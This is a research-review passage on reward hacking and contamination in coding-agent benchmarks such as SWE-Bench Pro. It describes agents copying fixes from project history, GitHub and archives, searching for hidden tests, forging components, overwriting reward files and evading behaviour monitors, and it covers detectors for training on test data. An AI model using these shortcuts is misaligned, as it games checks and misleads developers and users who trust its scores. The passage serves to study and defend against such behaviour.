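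Adams and colleagues report that the run's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose, but they do not say whether the benchmark supplied the reward. The training tasks may have had the same leak, so the agent may have learned to search the history during training and then done the same on the benchmark. Or the training tasks may have included the benchmark's own tasks. Scores did not jump on the other benchmarks the team compared, but that doesn't show which explanation is right. The team found the same leak in Multi-SWE-bench, so a general habit of searching the history should have raised scores there too, but the post doesn't list the benchmarks compared, so readers can't tell whether Multi-SWE-bench was among them.

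After the team removed the later history, agents tried to copy the original project from GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, the agents turned to web archives, package registries and another code host, not always successfully. The team found that agents working on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also searched for solutions, although its tasks do not come directly from public projects. In one task, GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex, was supposed to extract moves from a video, but it searched for them on a site about speedrunning (finishing video games as fast as possible).

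Some searches are hard to classify. In a task about a graphics program, an agent found a well-known short program that had inspired the task but was not its solution. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, because engineers are supposed to recognise when someone has solved a similar problem.

### When retrieval earns the reward

The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu AI, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Z.ai reported that the model searched for answers during training, and did so more often than its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. By Z.ai's account, the model downloaded solutions from GitHub, searched the file system for hidden evaluation files, and chained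 commands that found the secret test cases and fed them into a solution script.

Z.ai responded with a two-stage filter. Fixed rules flag suspicious actions, and a language model then judges whether each one is a shortcut. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* adds that the system returns dummy data for blocked actions, so the attempt can continue without the real solution.

To measure what such a filter changes, Alibaba's Qwen Team trained a Qwen-Turbo model by reinforcement learning with and without a behaviour monitor (*The Verification Horizon*, 2026). A pipeline made the training tasks from changes to GitHub projects. The monitor read the complete record of each rollout and reduced the reward for steps such as opening the original fix on GitHub. The team then evaluated both versions on three benchmarks and counted a pass as clean if the monitor had flagged nothing. Each total in the table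 is the sum of the clean and flagged passes that the team reports.

| Benchmark | All passes, no monitor | Clean passes, no monitor | All passes, monitor | Clean passes, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |
| Average | 68.8% | 40.2% | 61.1% | 60.5% |

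The model trained without the monitor has a pass rate about 8 points higher than the model trained with it, but its rate of clean passes is 20 points lower. Late in the unmonitored run, clean performance fell sharply while the verifier's pass rate could still rise. Helff and colleagues saw the same divergence between reward and accuracy with logic puzzles, but here it appeared on benchmarks that companies use to advertise their models.

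The 20-point gap reflects more than a difference in ability. A flagged pass counts as a failure even if the model could have fixed the bug without help, so 40.2 per cent probably understates what the unmonitored model can do. The other model's score may be too high because its training and its test used the same kind of monitor. Training against a monitor can teach a model to avoid the patterns the monitor detects while still looking for answers in other ways. The Qwen Team reduced this risk by having an AI reviewer search for new tricks after each training interval and adding them to the monitor. Running both models in a sealed environment, where they cannot retrieve answers, would test the result independently.

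### Scores after sealing the environment

Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, Composer, ran this kind of comparison on finished models. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain (2026) reran benchmarks in a strict harness that removes the project's history before the agent starts and restores it only for scoring. The harness also blocks internet access except to approved package registries, so the agent can still install software the project needs.

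| Model and setting | Benchmark | Standard harness | Strict harness | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
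| Opus 4.6 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.5 beat Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 in the standard harness but lose to it in the strict one. Ordinary reuse of test sets had mostly left rankings intact, as in the studies of ImageNet. A leak distorts comparisons more because some models exploit it far more than others.

Jain also had an AI agent read the records of all 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without seeing which had passed. The agent judged that 63 per cent of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. It also judged that the model had found the fix on the public web in 57 per cent of all attempts and had taken it from the project's history in 9 per cent. Jain does not report checking these judgements against human ones.

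A pass rate of 87.1 per cent means the model solved about 637 tasks, and about 400 of those involved a retrieved fix. Under the strict harness, the net number of solved tasks fell by only about 103. The model must therefore have been able to solve most of the rest of those 400 without looking up the answer, either by working out the fix or by remembering it.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repair of the benchmark by Scale AI and Reflection AI, gives a similar, independent figure. It reports that a frontier model copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved 237 of those tasks again. Losing the other 114 would lower its score on the full set of 731 tasks by 15.6 percentage points. Some of that loss would occur in any second run, because an agent's success varies by chance and the comparison included only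 tasks that the model had already solved.

But chance can't explain much of the effect. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures, while only 15 failures became passes. Chance alone would have produced about equal numbers of each.

None of these drops measures cheating exactly. Blocking the web also takes away documentation and other help that an engineer would use, which lowers scores for legitimate reasons. Jain notes that the gaps depend on the prompt, and that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when told to work without stopping. Cursor was also using older copies of the SWE-bench environments, from before the benchmark's makers removed the later history.

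### Tests that reject correct work

Leaks let a model pass tasks without solving them itself. OpenAI documented in two audits that the same benchmarks have also failed agents whose work was correct.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected with the help of software engineers in 2024. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of those tasks. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests accepted only one particular implementation, and in another 18.8 per cent the tests checked for functions that the task description didn't mention.

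One task, for example, is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a helper function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that names its function differently fails. The audit covered only tasks that were difficult for models, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the 500.

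OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026). The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of the public tasks, while a separate review by engineers counted 249, or 34.1 per cent. In one task, the description shows a line that begins with one space, but the hidden tests require two. Other tests were too weak and accepted incomplete work.

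Overly strict tests make leaked solutions more valuable. If a test requires a name that the task description doesn't give, an honest solution will usually fail, while a copied or remembered one will pass. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its auditors had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an edit_only parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning referred to the software version that introduced it. Training on such tasks would strongly reinforce copying and recall, because exploits spread fastest where honest attempts rarely pass.

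The SWE-Bench Pro scores fit this account. OpenAI's agent review found faults in 27.4 per cent of the tasks. Weak tests accounted for 4.1 points of that, which leaves about 23 per cent of tasks with faults that tend to reject honest work. A model that failed all of those would score at most 77 per cent. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 per cent in Cursor's standard harness and 73.0 per cent in the strict one. This evidence is only suggestive, because an agent can sometimes guess what a strict test requires.

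Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, far more than the 30 per cent that OpenAI estimated to be broken. Their count includes every task that received a task-specific change, and for 223 tasks the only such change was to the grading files. They classified the main defect in 403 of the 480 as a kind that makes correct solutions fail. Engineers spent a total of 404 hours on the flagged tasks. Whenever a flagged task's instructions were rewritten, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to pass the hidden tests using only the new text.

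On the 642 remaining tasks, Opus 5 solves 99.4 per cent with the network closed. Repairing the tests raises scores and sealing the environment lowers them, so the original benchmark's two errors partly cancelled out. Correcting only one would have made some models' scores less accurate.

### Leak, memory or habit?

An agent can produce the known fix because the environment leaks it, because the model memorized it from training text, or because the model learned to search for answers. These causes often occur together, and each requires a different comparison.

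| Explanation | Comparison that isolates it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime leak | The same model on the same tasks, with the leak open and closed | Jain: SWE-Bench Pro scores fall by between less than 1 and 20.7 points |
| Contamination | The model reproduces the fix without access to the project or the web | OpenAI: models from three companies did so for some tasks |
| Learned habit | Two copies of a model, trained with and without a penalty for retrieval | Qwen Team: the monitor flagged 37.8% of one copy's test attempts and 1.3% of the other's |

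The evidence about leaks is the strongest, because researchers can close a leak without changing the model. This evidence also covers the most models.

To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each SWE-bench Verified task. GPT-5 had the answers, so a second model checked the strongest cases for questions that gave too much away. All three models reproduced some fixes or descriptions in detail, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's identifier. The models had clearly seen some of the tasks, but the probe can't measure how many points this added to their scores. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory.

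Habits are harder to trace to training in commercial models. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 faced the same leaks on SWE-Bench Pro, but sealing them lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than 1 point and Opus 4.8's by 14.1 points. The difference must come from the models, but it could reflect a stronger tendency to search for answers or greater skill at finding them. The scores are not enough to determine whether reinforcement learning was responsible.

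Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models would still search for existing solutions in an environment that contained none. The 20 tasks came from a private collection based on three large projects, including the Linux kernel, and none appeared in the published benchmarks. Gui removed all later history, blocked network access and made the files read-only. Eight recent models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, attempted each task three times, with Opus 4.8 as a baseline.

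Nearly all of them tried to recover the answer on at least some tasks, mostly the harder ones. They typically began with honest work and turned to looking for the answer when that stalled. In one DeepSeek run, the model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be stored in the project. It looked for commits beyond the current one, looked for leftover objects in the project's database, tried to reach the Linux kernel's website, and searched the disk for another copy of the source code, giving up only when all of these failed.

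Gui argues that models learn this shortcut in training environments that leak. The experiment supports the claim that the behaviour persists on new tasks without a leak, but Gui trained no models, so it doesn't test where the behaviour came from. The Qwen Team's comparison is better evidence of the behaviour's origin, though it covers only one model family. Gui's categories are also broad. They count listing the computer's installed libraries as a severe form of cheating, although this can be an ordinary step in investigating a bug.

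Opus 4.8 made no such attempts, apart from inspecting installed packages in a task about a build failure, which Gui accepts as normal work. Gui concludes that newer Claude models no longer have the problem users reported in earlier ones. Jain's audit contradicts this, since the same model looked up the fix in more than half of its attempts on SWE-Bench Pro. The two studies used different harnesses, prompts and tasks, and Gui's agents could only read files and propose a plan. A model's behavior in one environment is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

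### What hardening achieves

Leaks like these are common. Gui cites BenchJack, a project that audited benchmarks for AI agents and found exploitable flaws in nearly all of them. In response, recent benchmarks restrict what an agent can access and separate its workspace from the verifier.

Dan and colleagues restrict access by deleting the project's later history and letting the agent contact only the server that runs the model. When they left the network open, 32 of 642 attempts by Opus 5 contacted sites that host code, and 25 downloaded the project that the task came from. Jain's harness is more permissive because it allows access to package registries, which may contain later releases of the same software with the bug already fixed. Poolside's agents had searched registries for such releases.

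After the network was closed, some agents used a different exploit and forged software components that they could no longer download. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, edited the shared store of components on three tasks, outside the files it was supposed to submit. The original verifier ran in the same container as the agent and accepted such work. It would even have accepted an agent that fixed nothing and replaced the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED". Dan and colleagues now copy only the agent's changes to the project into a fresh container and run the tests there, where the forgeries fail.

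In *Multi-Step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) attacked their own verifiers during development. Their benchmark has 69 tasks, and in each one an agent extends a single project through 5 to 15 stages. One attack left a background program running that overwrote the reward file. Another, in a task about speeding up encryption, stored the answers to repeated inputs and appeared to run 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. A third read the expected outputs from the disk and passed 62 of 133 test cases.

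Each successful attack led to a new check. The verifier now passes the score through a channel that the agent can't write to, changes the inputs for each speed measurement, and runs the agent's code without permission to read the expected outputs. Some tasks rely on public test suites, whose answers a model could have memorized, so Zeng and colleagues also score the agent on altered versions of those tests.

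### What hardening misses

Developers can block only the exploits they have thought of. Before its experiment with the monitor, the Qwen Team had already removed later history from its training tasks and switched off the network wherever a task didn't need it. In a separate analysis of rollouts on such tasks, agents still searched the project's history in 21 per cent of cases, and those rollouts passed slightly less often than average. But 4 per cent of rollouts retrieved some form of the solution, and these passed 72 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent overall. Hardening had removed the advantage of searching the history, but training could still reinforce retrieving the solution. The difference in pass rates may understate how much retrieval helps if agents use it mainly on difficult tasks, as Gui found.

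Thirteen of the 69 tasks in *Multi-Step SWE* allow public internet access, and the Terminal-Bench speedrun task requires a video from YouTube. Adams and colleagues argue that an agent with network access will always be able to find a leaked solution. They still don't want to remove the web from every test, because users expect agents to search it. A fully sealed benchmark avoids false passes but has a larger transfer gap.

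For tasks that must stay open, the remaining defences target the model's behaviour. Poolside added a sentence to the prompt that forbade copying solutions from the web or the project's history. In early tests on a model especially prone to reward hacking, the sentence reduced the hacking but did not end it. It also makes the rule explicit, so a developer can fairly penalise a model for breaking it. Language models that read the records can detect violations, and Poolside found them very effective at catching particular known tricks. They miss tricks that nobody has described to them, so the company also has people and AI agents read samples continually.

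A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In one of Cursor's examples, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 and failed because the computer had a newer version of the program. It inferred that somebody had already fixed the bug and began searching for the fix. Jain warns that recognising a test could also change behaviour in subtler ways that a sealed environment wouldn't prevent.

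Sealing the environment also does not remove what a model memorized in training. The projects and fixes in SWE-Bench Pro V2 are older than the models that Dan and colleagues tested, so some of the 99.4 per cent may come from memory. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge the same possibility for their tasks, although their best model completed only 18.5 per cent of its attempts. In one of Gui's runs, GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that the original project contained a fix and tried to download it to check. If it had recalled the fix's code, it could have written the answer without running any suspicious commands, and neither the sandbox nor a monitor of its actions would have recorded anything unusual.

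## Can an outsider detect that test questions were used in training?

A developer can search its own training data for test questions, but an outsider usually has only the finished model and must infer from its behaviour what it was trained on. Methods that detect fine-tuning data perform close to guessing after RLVR, and methods designed for RLVR have so far done poorly when other teams tested them. Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions is more dependable, but it can't show how the old questions got into its training.

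### Why the usual detectors fail

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning train a model to predict a given text by minimizing the sum of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. This training makes the text more likely under the model, so most detectors measure the likelihood of a question or its reference solution. The simplest use the average loss per token, or perplexity, which is the exponential of that average. Min-K% averages only over the least likely tokens, because text the model hasn't seen tends to contain a few tokens with very low probability.

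RLVR trains the model on its own responses. The verifier may check them against the stored answer, but no update directly raises the probability of a reference solution. To measure the consequence, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained Qwen2-7B with GRPO on 640 questions, 64 of them from MATH-500, and held out 64 other MATH-500 questions. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on reference solutions for the same number of passes.

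Researchers usually rate such detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random question from training than to a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The loss-based detector's AUC was 0.491 at the start, 0.908 after two passes of fine-tuning, and 0.494 after two passes of RLVR.

After RLVR, the model assigned lower probability to the reference solutions, and their loss rose by 0.56. But the loss on the held-out solutions rose by almost exactly the same amount, so the detector could not tell the two sets apart.

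### Self-Critique, step by step

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, designed a detector for RLVR called Self-Critique. Reinforcement learning narrows a model's responses, so that it keeps returning to lines of reasoning that earned rewards. This also happens on unseen questions, so Tao and colleagues test how easily the model can leave its first line of reasoning:

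1. The model answers the question, always choosing the most likely next token. At each token, the method records the entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and about 0.69 when it is split evenly between two tokens.
2. The model receives the question again, together with its first answer and a request for a different solution. The method records a second sequence of entropies.
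3. The method adds zeros to the shorter sequence, computes the cosine similarity of the two, and multiplies it by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. With a cosine of 0.9 and responses of 400 and 500 tokens, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

A high score means that the model stayed on much the same path despite the request, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign that it trained on the question. The prompt must include the model's first answer, since detection fell to near chance when they left it out and only asked for an unconventional solution. The method also needs token probabilities, although those of the three most likely tokens at each position are nearly enough.

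To test the detector, they built RL-MIA, a set of training runs in which they knew which test questions each model had seen. They added 15 of the 30 questions from AIME 2024 and 15 of the 30 from AIME 2025 to about 46,000 other mathematics problems, and kept the rest as unseen questions. Because AIME 2024 might have been in the models' pretraining data, they also generated two kinds of logic puzzle. In Knights and Knaves, every character either always lies or always tells the truth. In SAT puzzles, the task is to find values that make a logical formula true. For these puzzles, they added 50 test puzzles to 950 or 450 training puzzles.

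*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) later trained the same two models on the puzzles and ran Self-Critique again. The table shows the AUC in both studies.

| Test questions | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Qwen2.5-7B, re-run | DeepSeek-Math-7B, original | DeepSeek-Math-7B, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.72 | – | 0.67 | – |
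| AIME 2025 | 0.72 | – | 0.61 | – |
| Knights and Knaves | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| SAT | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

In the original study, Self-Critique averaged 0.70 and 0.64 on the two models, while perplexity averaged 0.51 and 0.53. The AIME figures are uncertain because each compares only 15 trained questions with 15 unseen ones, which gives a standard error of about 0.11 for a detector that performs at chance. In the re-run, Self-Critique's advantage on the puzzles mostly disappeared. Tao and colleagues don't report whether the added questions raised the models' accuracy, so their results can't show whether Self-Critique detects contamination that distorts a score.

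### Repetitive answers and internal layers

Zhang, Yue and colleagues use the narrowing of responses more directly. Their detector, Min-kNN Distance, needs only sampled answers, so it can be used on most closed models. It samples 32 responses to a question and measures the distance between each pair as the number of character edits needed to turn one into the other, relative to their length. It then finds each response's distance to its nearest neighbour and averages the ten smallest of these distances. A low average means the model keeps writing nearly the same solution.

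After 50 steps of one training run, nearly the same number of three-word reasoning fragments recurred across the model's responses to trained questions (856) and unseen ones (840). After 200 steps, the counts were 4,673 for trained questions and 3,476 for unseen ones. The detector's AUC averaged 0.70 over eight models and ranged from 0.57 to 0.80.

Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, look for traces inside the model. They take a question and several similar ones, blank out key information in each, and record how the model's internal activations change at every layer. They then measure how far the activations move for the original question compared with the similar ones, whether the activations move in the same direction, and how much they vary when the blanked question is reworded. The final score averages these measures over all layers. This requires the model's weights, so the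 method can't be applied to a model available only as a service.

LaRA reached an AUC of 0.80 on the LIMR model, 0.63 on Eurus and 0.54 on Olmo, with 30 trained and 30 unseen questions for each. But the unseen questions all came from AIME 2026, while the trained ones came from older sources that could also have been in the models' pretraining data. LaRA may therefore have detected the source of a question or earlier exposure to it. Perplexity should barely respond to RLVR, yet it reached 0.73 on LIMR and 0.68 on Eurus with the same questions, which makes this explanation more plausible. The evaluation of Min-kNN Distance on open models has a similar problem, because its trained and unseen questions also came from different collections.

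Such mismatches can make a detector look accurate even when there is no contamination. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) applied a perplexity detector to coding questions and general-knowledge questions, none of which the model had trained on. The detector separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.908.

The main test used trained and unseen questions from the same sources. The model was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, trained on about 2.5 million examples, ending with reinforcement learning on 170,000 prompts. On the final model, Self-Critique scored between 0.49 and 0.52 in four subject areas, and Min-kNN Distance scored between 0.47 and 0.57. The best method overall averaged only 0.529 across all stages of training.

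This is strong evidence that current detectors miss test questions scattered through a large training set. It is weaker evidence about a developer who trains for many passes on a few hundred benchmark questions, since repetition on a small set should be easier to detect. At least in fine-tuning, Min-K% works much better on smaller sets, with an average AUC of 0.80 after training on 10,000 examples and 0.50 after training on 100,000.

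### Later training can hide earlier contamination

Reinforcement learning can weaken even a clear trace left by fine-tuning on test questions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mixture that included half the questions from six benchmarks, with solutions from a stronger model. They then trained the model with GRPO on other questions. The AUC of a loss-based detector fell from 0.75 to 0.61, and after a longer run it was near chance.

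The benchmark scores stayed inflated after GRPO. The contaminated model averaged 45.6 per cent, compared with 40.5 for a model that went through both stages without any test questions. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the loss of evidence mainly to GRPO's clipping rule. Because clipping is a standard part of the algorithm, a developer could hide contamination this way without intending to.

Using the test questions only in the reinforcement learning stage had no consistent effect on scores. The Qwen model averaged 39.7 per cent with them and 40.5 without, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 37.6 with them and 35.4 without. This agrees with the small effect Chen and colleagues found. Contamination can also escape detection even when no further training follows it. When Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a finished reasoning model on test questions with worked reasoning, its average score rose by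 about 12 points, yet nearly all the detectors performed close to chance.

Exposure in pretraining can also mask later use of the same questions in reinforcement learning. Tao and colleagues added half of the GSM8K test set to a reinforcement learning run and found that the Self-Critique detector had an AUC of only 0.59. On the 10% of questions with the weakest signs of pretraining exposure, the AUC rose to 0.88. The partial-prompt probe that Wu and colleagues used on Qwen mainly detects exposure in pretraining rather than in reinforcement learning.

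### Comparing an old test with a new twin

Instead of looking for these traces, an outsider can compare the model's scores on the old test and on a new one, with questions written in the same way and at the same difficulty. A model that has learned the particular questions in the old test should do worse on the new one. GSM1k, a well-known example from 2024, has newly written problems in the style of GSM8K. Tao and colleagues cite the study behind it as evidence that GSM8K had leaked into pretraining data.

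A small comparison of this kind in the experiment by Dai and colleagues worked where the loss-based detector failed. Before RLVR, the model solved 14.1 per cent of the MATH-500 questions chosen for training and 13.2 per cent of the held-out ones. Afterwards it solved 17.0 and 8.8 per cent. The final gap of 8.2 points has a 95 per cent interval from 0.8 to 15.9, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. More than half of the growth in the gap came from a decline on the held-out questions, which testing only the trained questions would have missed.

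A twin test needs many questions. If a model attempts each question once and scores near 50 per cent, its scores on two sets of 500 questions can differ by about 6 points by chance. On two AIME exams of 30 questions each, they can differ by about 25 points. Detecting an effect of 1 point, about the largest that Chen and colleagues measured in their main comparison, would take roughly 19,000 questions in each set.

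The new questions may also be harder than the old ones, as happened when Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet. Testing several models helps, because extra difficulty should lower all their scores. But weaker models may lose more on harder questions, so the fairest comparison is with models that scored similarly on the old test. A twin test can't detect a verifier exploit or a runtime leak that works equally well on both sets.

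### What word-overlap filtering misses

Developers often say that they removed test questions from their training data. A common method is to delete any training example that shares a long enough run of words with a test question. This takes little compute and catches exact copies, but it misses reworded questions.

The 2^24 question from MATH-500 and its reworded version, for example, have the same solution but share only a few words in a row, with "positive integers n > 1" changed to "whole numbers n above 1". A filter that requires eight matching words in a row would keep the reworded question. A translation, like some of the GPQA questions in the training data of Soofi S, may share no words with the original.

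Lowering the threshold creates false alarms. For example, Gwak and colleagues print two unrelated problems that both end with "Present the answer in LaTeX format", so a filter looking for six shared words would match them. Comparing questions by meaning can catch more rewording, but someone then has to decide how similar two problems must be to count as the same.

Detectors based on behaviour depend less on exact wording. When Zhang, Yue and colleagues reworded the training questions of one model, the AUC of Min-kNN Distance fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. The method may therefore help find reworded copies, but for the same reason a positive result doesn't show which version the model trained on.

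### What can be proved about a closed model?

No current detector can reliably identify whether a single question was used in training. Even a detector with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would wrongly flag about 25 questions in a 500-question benchmark if none of them had been used in training.

Weak signals from many individual questions can together give evidence about a whole benchmark. With 500 old questions and 500 new ones, the AUC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.018, so an AUC of 0.55 would be hard to explain by chance. It would still be weak evidence of training on the old questions if the two sets differed in topic, style or difficulty. An outsider using a detector therefore needs new questions that closely match the test, as they would for comparing scores.

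If the twin is well matched, a large drop in score is good evidence that the old score overstates the model's ability on such questions. That may be all a prospective user needs to know. The drop doesn't show whether the questions entered through pretraining, fine-tuning or RLVR, or whether anyone included them deliberately. Min-kNN Distance also detects questions used in distillation, where a model imitates another model's answers, with an AUC of 0.76 in one test. The absence of a drop or a detector signal is weaker evidence that the questions weren't used, because contamination has often escaped detection.

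Only the developer can confirm which questions each stage of training used, how many attempts the model made at them, and which filters removed copies. The developer's records are also the only direct evidence of whether the team chose checkpoints by their benchmark scores, because choosing them this way adds no test questions to training.

Training data is much more useful to outsiders than a statement that the data is clean. Outsiders found the GPQA questions in Soofi S by examining its training data. Zhang, Yue and colleagues note that many open releases include only the model trained by RLVR, without the model it started from or the questions used. Publishing those questions would let others search for copied or reworded test questions, though they would still have to trust that the list was complete.

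## Which kinds of held-out test exist, and what does each protect against?

A held-out test is a set of tasks that developers are not supposed to train on. Its makers can set aside part of an existing collection, write new questions, generate them with a program, keep them secret, or invent a new type of task. They can also keep the old questions and grade the answers differently. Each method prevents only some of the possible overlaps between training and testing, which can share questions, reworded questions, a verifier or template, or a leak in the environment.

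### A random split of one collection

The simplest way to make a held-out test is to shuffle a collection of questions and reserve part of it. Because the split is random, the two parts are equally difficult on average, so a model that scores much higher on the part it trained on has probably memorised answers. Anyone can usually download both parts with their answers, so the split protects the test only if developers don't train on the reserved part.

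But both parts share the collection's peculiarities, such as its wording and answer format, and a question in one part may have a near-copy in the other. Chen and colleagues suspected that this similarity explained why training on either part gave nearly the same test score.

The ARC-AGI-2 benchmark has three evaluation sets that were matched for difficulty instead of being split at random. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, matched the sets using tests with more than 400 people. It expects a system's scores on them to differ by less than 1 point if nobody has overfitted.

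*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that a solver scored 76.1 per cent on the public set and 72.9 per cent on one of the unpublished sets. This 3.2-point gap is weak evidence of overfitting. With two sets of 120 unrelated tasks, the difference between two scores near 75 per cent has a standard error of about 5.6 points, although matching the sets should reduce this. Land also had to run the unpublished tasks under stricter data rules, which lowered the solver's accuracy.

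Matched sets can't show whether a model has practised the type of task, because that practice raises its scores on all of them. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the winner of that year's competition used synthetic data heavily and solved 24 per cent of the private tasks. They argue that reasoning models' performance still depends on how well their knowledge covers a domain, and that this has created new forms of benchmark contamination.

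### Questions newer than the model

A model can't have trained on a question that nobody had written yet. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) records when each programming contest problem came out, so an evaluator can test a model using only problems newer than its training data. Only the organisers have the problems and answers before a contest, but they are usually public afterwards.

Codestral, a coding model, solved 36.5 per cent of the problems released between May 2023 and January 2024 but only 28.3 per cent of later ones, which may have been harder. The evidence of contamination is stronger for two other models, because their scores dropped at different times and a general rise in difficulty would have lowered both at once. A DeepSeek model did much worse on problems released after August 2023, just before the model's own release, while GPT-4o's drop began in November, its official training cut-off.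 The drops occurred mainly on problems from one site, LeetCode.

*MathArena* (2025) does the same with mathematics competitions. It tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions held in 2025, and found signs of contamination in older benchmarks as well as real progress. The competitions averaged only 23 problems each, so a score near 50 per cent on a single competition has a standard error of about 10 points, compared with about 4 points for all 162 problems.

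A new question guards against contamination only for models trained before it was published. A model's published cut-off date can also be misleading, because it often covers only pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, reports results on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to January 2025, after its base model's July 2024 cut-off. Those problems could not have been in the pretraining text, but reinforcement learning came later and could have used newer questions. An evaluator therefore needs to know the date of the newest task used in any stage of training.

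New contests also resemble old ones in style, so a model trained on thousands of contest problems will be well prepared for the next contest but not necessarily for maintaining software.

### Questions generated by a program

A program can generate a fresh test, with answers, for every evaluation. Nobody needs to store the questions beforehand, so they can't leak. Wu and colleagues built their RandomCalculation problems this way.

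However, generated questions can differ much less than they seem to. For example, a template based on the earlier MATH-500 question could be "For how many whole numbers n above 1 is p^k a perfect nth power?" Using the 25 primes below 100 as p and the exponents from 2 to 100 as k gives 2,475 questions. Whatever p is, the answer is the number of divisors of k, minus one. There are only ten different answers, and a model that always answers 3 would score 32 per cent. Training on a few hundred of these questions could teach a model to solve all of them.

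*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on ARC Prize's newest benchmark, describes a test that can expose such repetition. The designers check whether one program can solve two tasks and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it can, the tasks are probably too similar. The perfect-power questions would fail this test because the same short program solves them all.

A generated test protects well against memorised answers but poorly against training on problems from the same generator. Unlike a handwritten test, it can also have thousands of wrong answers because of one bug in the generator.

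### Questions kept private

SWE-Bench Pro, the coding benchmark in which OpenAI later found many faulty public tasks, also has two unpublished parts. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) divide its 1,865 tasks as follows.

| Part | Tasks | Source | Who can see the tasks | Best score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Everyone | 23.3% |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private projects from startups | Scale AI, which publishes only results | 17.8% |
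| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale AI | Kept for later checks |

The held-out tasks resemble the public ones but come from different projects. A model that has learned the public projects in detail should do worse on the held-out tasks, and a random split of tasks from the same projects might not reveal this. An agent with internet access might still find the original fixes for the held-out tasks at runtime, because they are in open-source code. The fixes for the commercial tasks are much harder to find.

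Deng and colleagues also chose open-source projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the same licence. They expect this to discourage developers from including the code in commercial training data. But later audits showed that the licences do not stop an agent from downloading a fix during the test.

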